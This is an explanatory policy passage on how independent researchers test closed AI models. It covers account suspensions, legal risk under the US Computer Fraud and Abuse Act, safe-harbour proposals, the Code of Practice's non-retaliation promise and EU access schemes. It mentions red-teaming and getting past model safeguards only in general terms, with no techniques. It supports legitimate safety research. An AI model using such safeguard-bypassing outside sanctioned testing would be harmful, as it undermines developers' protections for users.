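Most people who study closed models have no contract with the developer and no government backing. They use ordinary paid accounts, and the terms of service usually forbid the outputs they are trying to produce. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that developers may suspend or close researchers' accounts for producing them, and that few developers offered an adequate way to appeal.

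The report cites Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing public interest research. For example, researchers testing whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted material lost several paid accounts without a refund.

Some researchers also fear prosecution or a lawsuit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second offence, holding that someone who may use a database does not exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who sends a model forbidden questions is arguably only breaking a contract. But Harrington and Vermeulen say that it is unclear how the law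 applies to someone who gets past a model's safeguards, and that this uncertainty discourages research.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Developers would promise not to sue these people and to protect their accounts from suspension. Protecting accounts matters as much in practice as ruling out lawsuits, because a company can end a research project by closing an account without going to court.

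Criminals might also claim to be researchers, so a developer could require applicants to identify themselves or provide a separate place for testing. Several developers provided one at a large public event in 2023, where visitors tried to make models misbehave. Harrington and Vermeulen report that visitors used secure laptops and that the event's special APIs did not ban people for inappropriate prompts.

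Of the developers compared, only OpenAI and Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour for good-faith security research by August 2024. It was unclear whether this protected people looking for safety problems, such as dangerous answers, as well as those looking for conventional security flaws.

The Code of Practice has since adopted part of the idea. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a released model, if the evaluators meet conditions such as these: they must not deliberately disrupt the service or endanger the public, and they must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. But the promise covers evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, so a student who finds a serious problem through an ordinary account would not clearly qualify.

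Harrington and Vermeulen's most ambitious recommendation is that policymakers create a programme in which an independent body, rather than developers, decides which researchers get access. The EU already does something similar for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks.

An independent body would still have to decide who counts as a researcher. One definition in EU law requires a link to a university or another organisation whose main purpose is research or education. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this could exclude groups that also campaign, which are more likely to study social harms.

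UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary's proposals, presented before a ministerial meeting on 1 December 2026, include placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that build advanced models.

For now, an independent researcher's best way to inspect a closed model's internals without the developer's approval may be to join the Commission's pool of experts for Article 92 evaluations. The Commission would have to select her and then decide to open an evaluation, and she would investigate its questions rather than her own.
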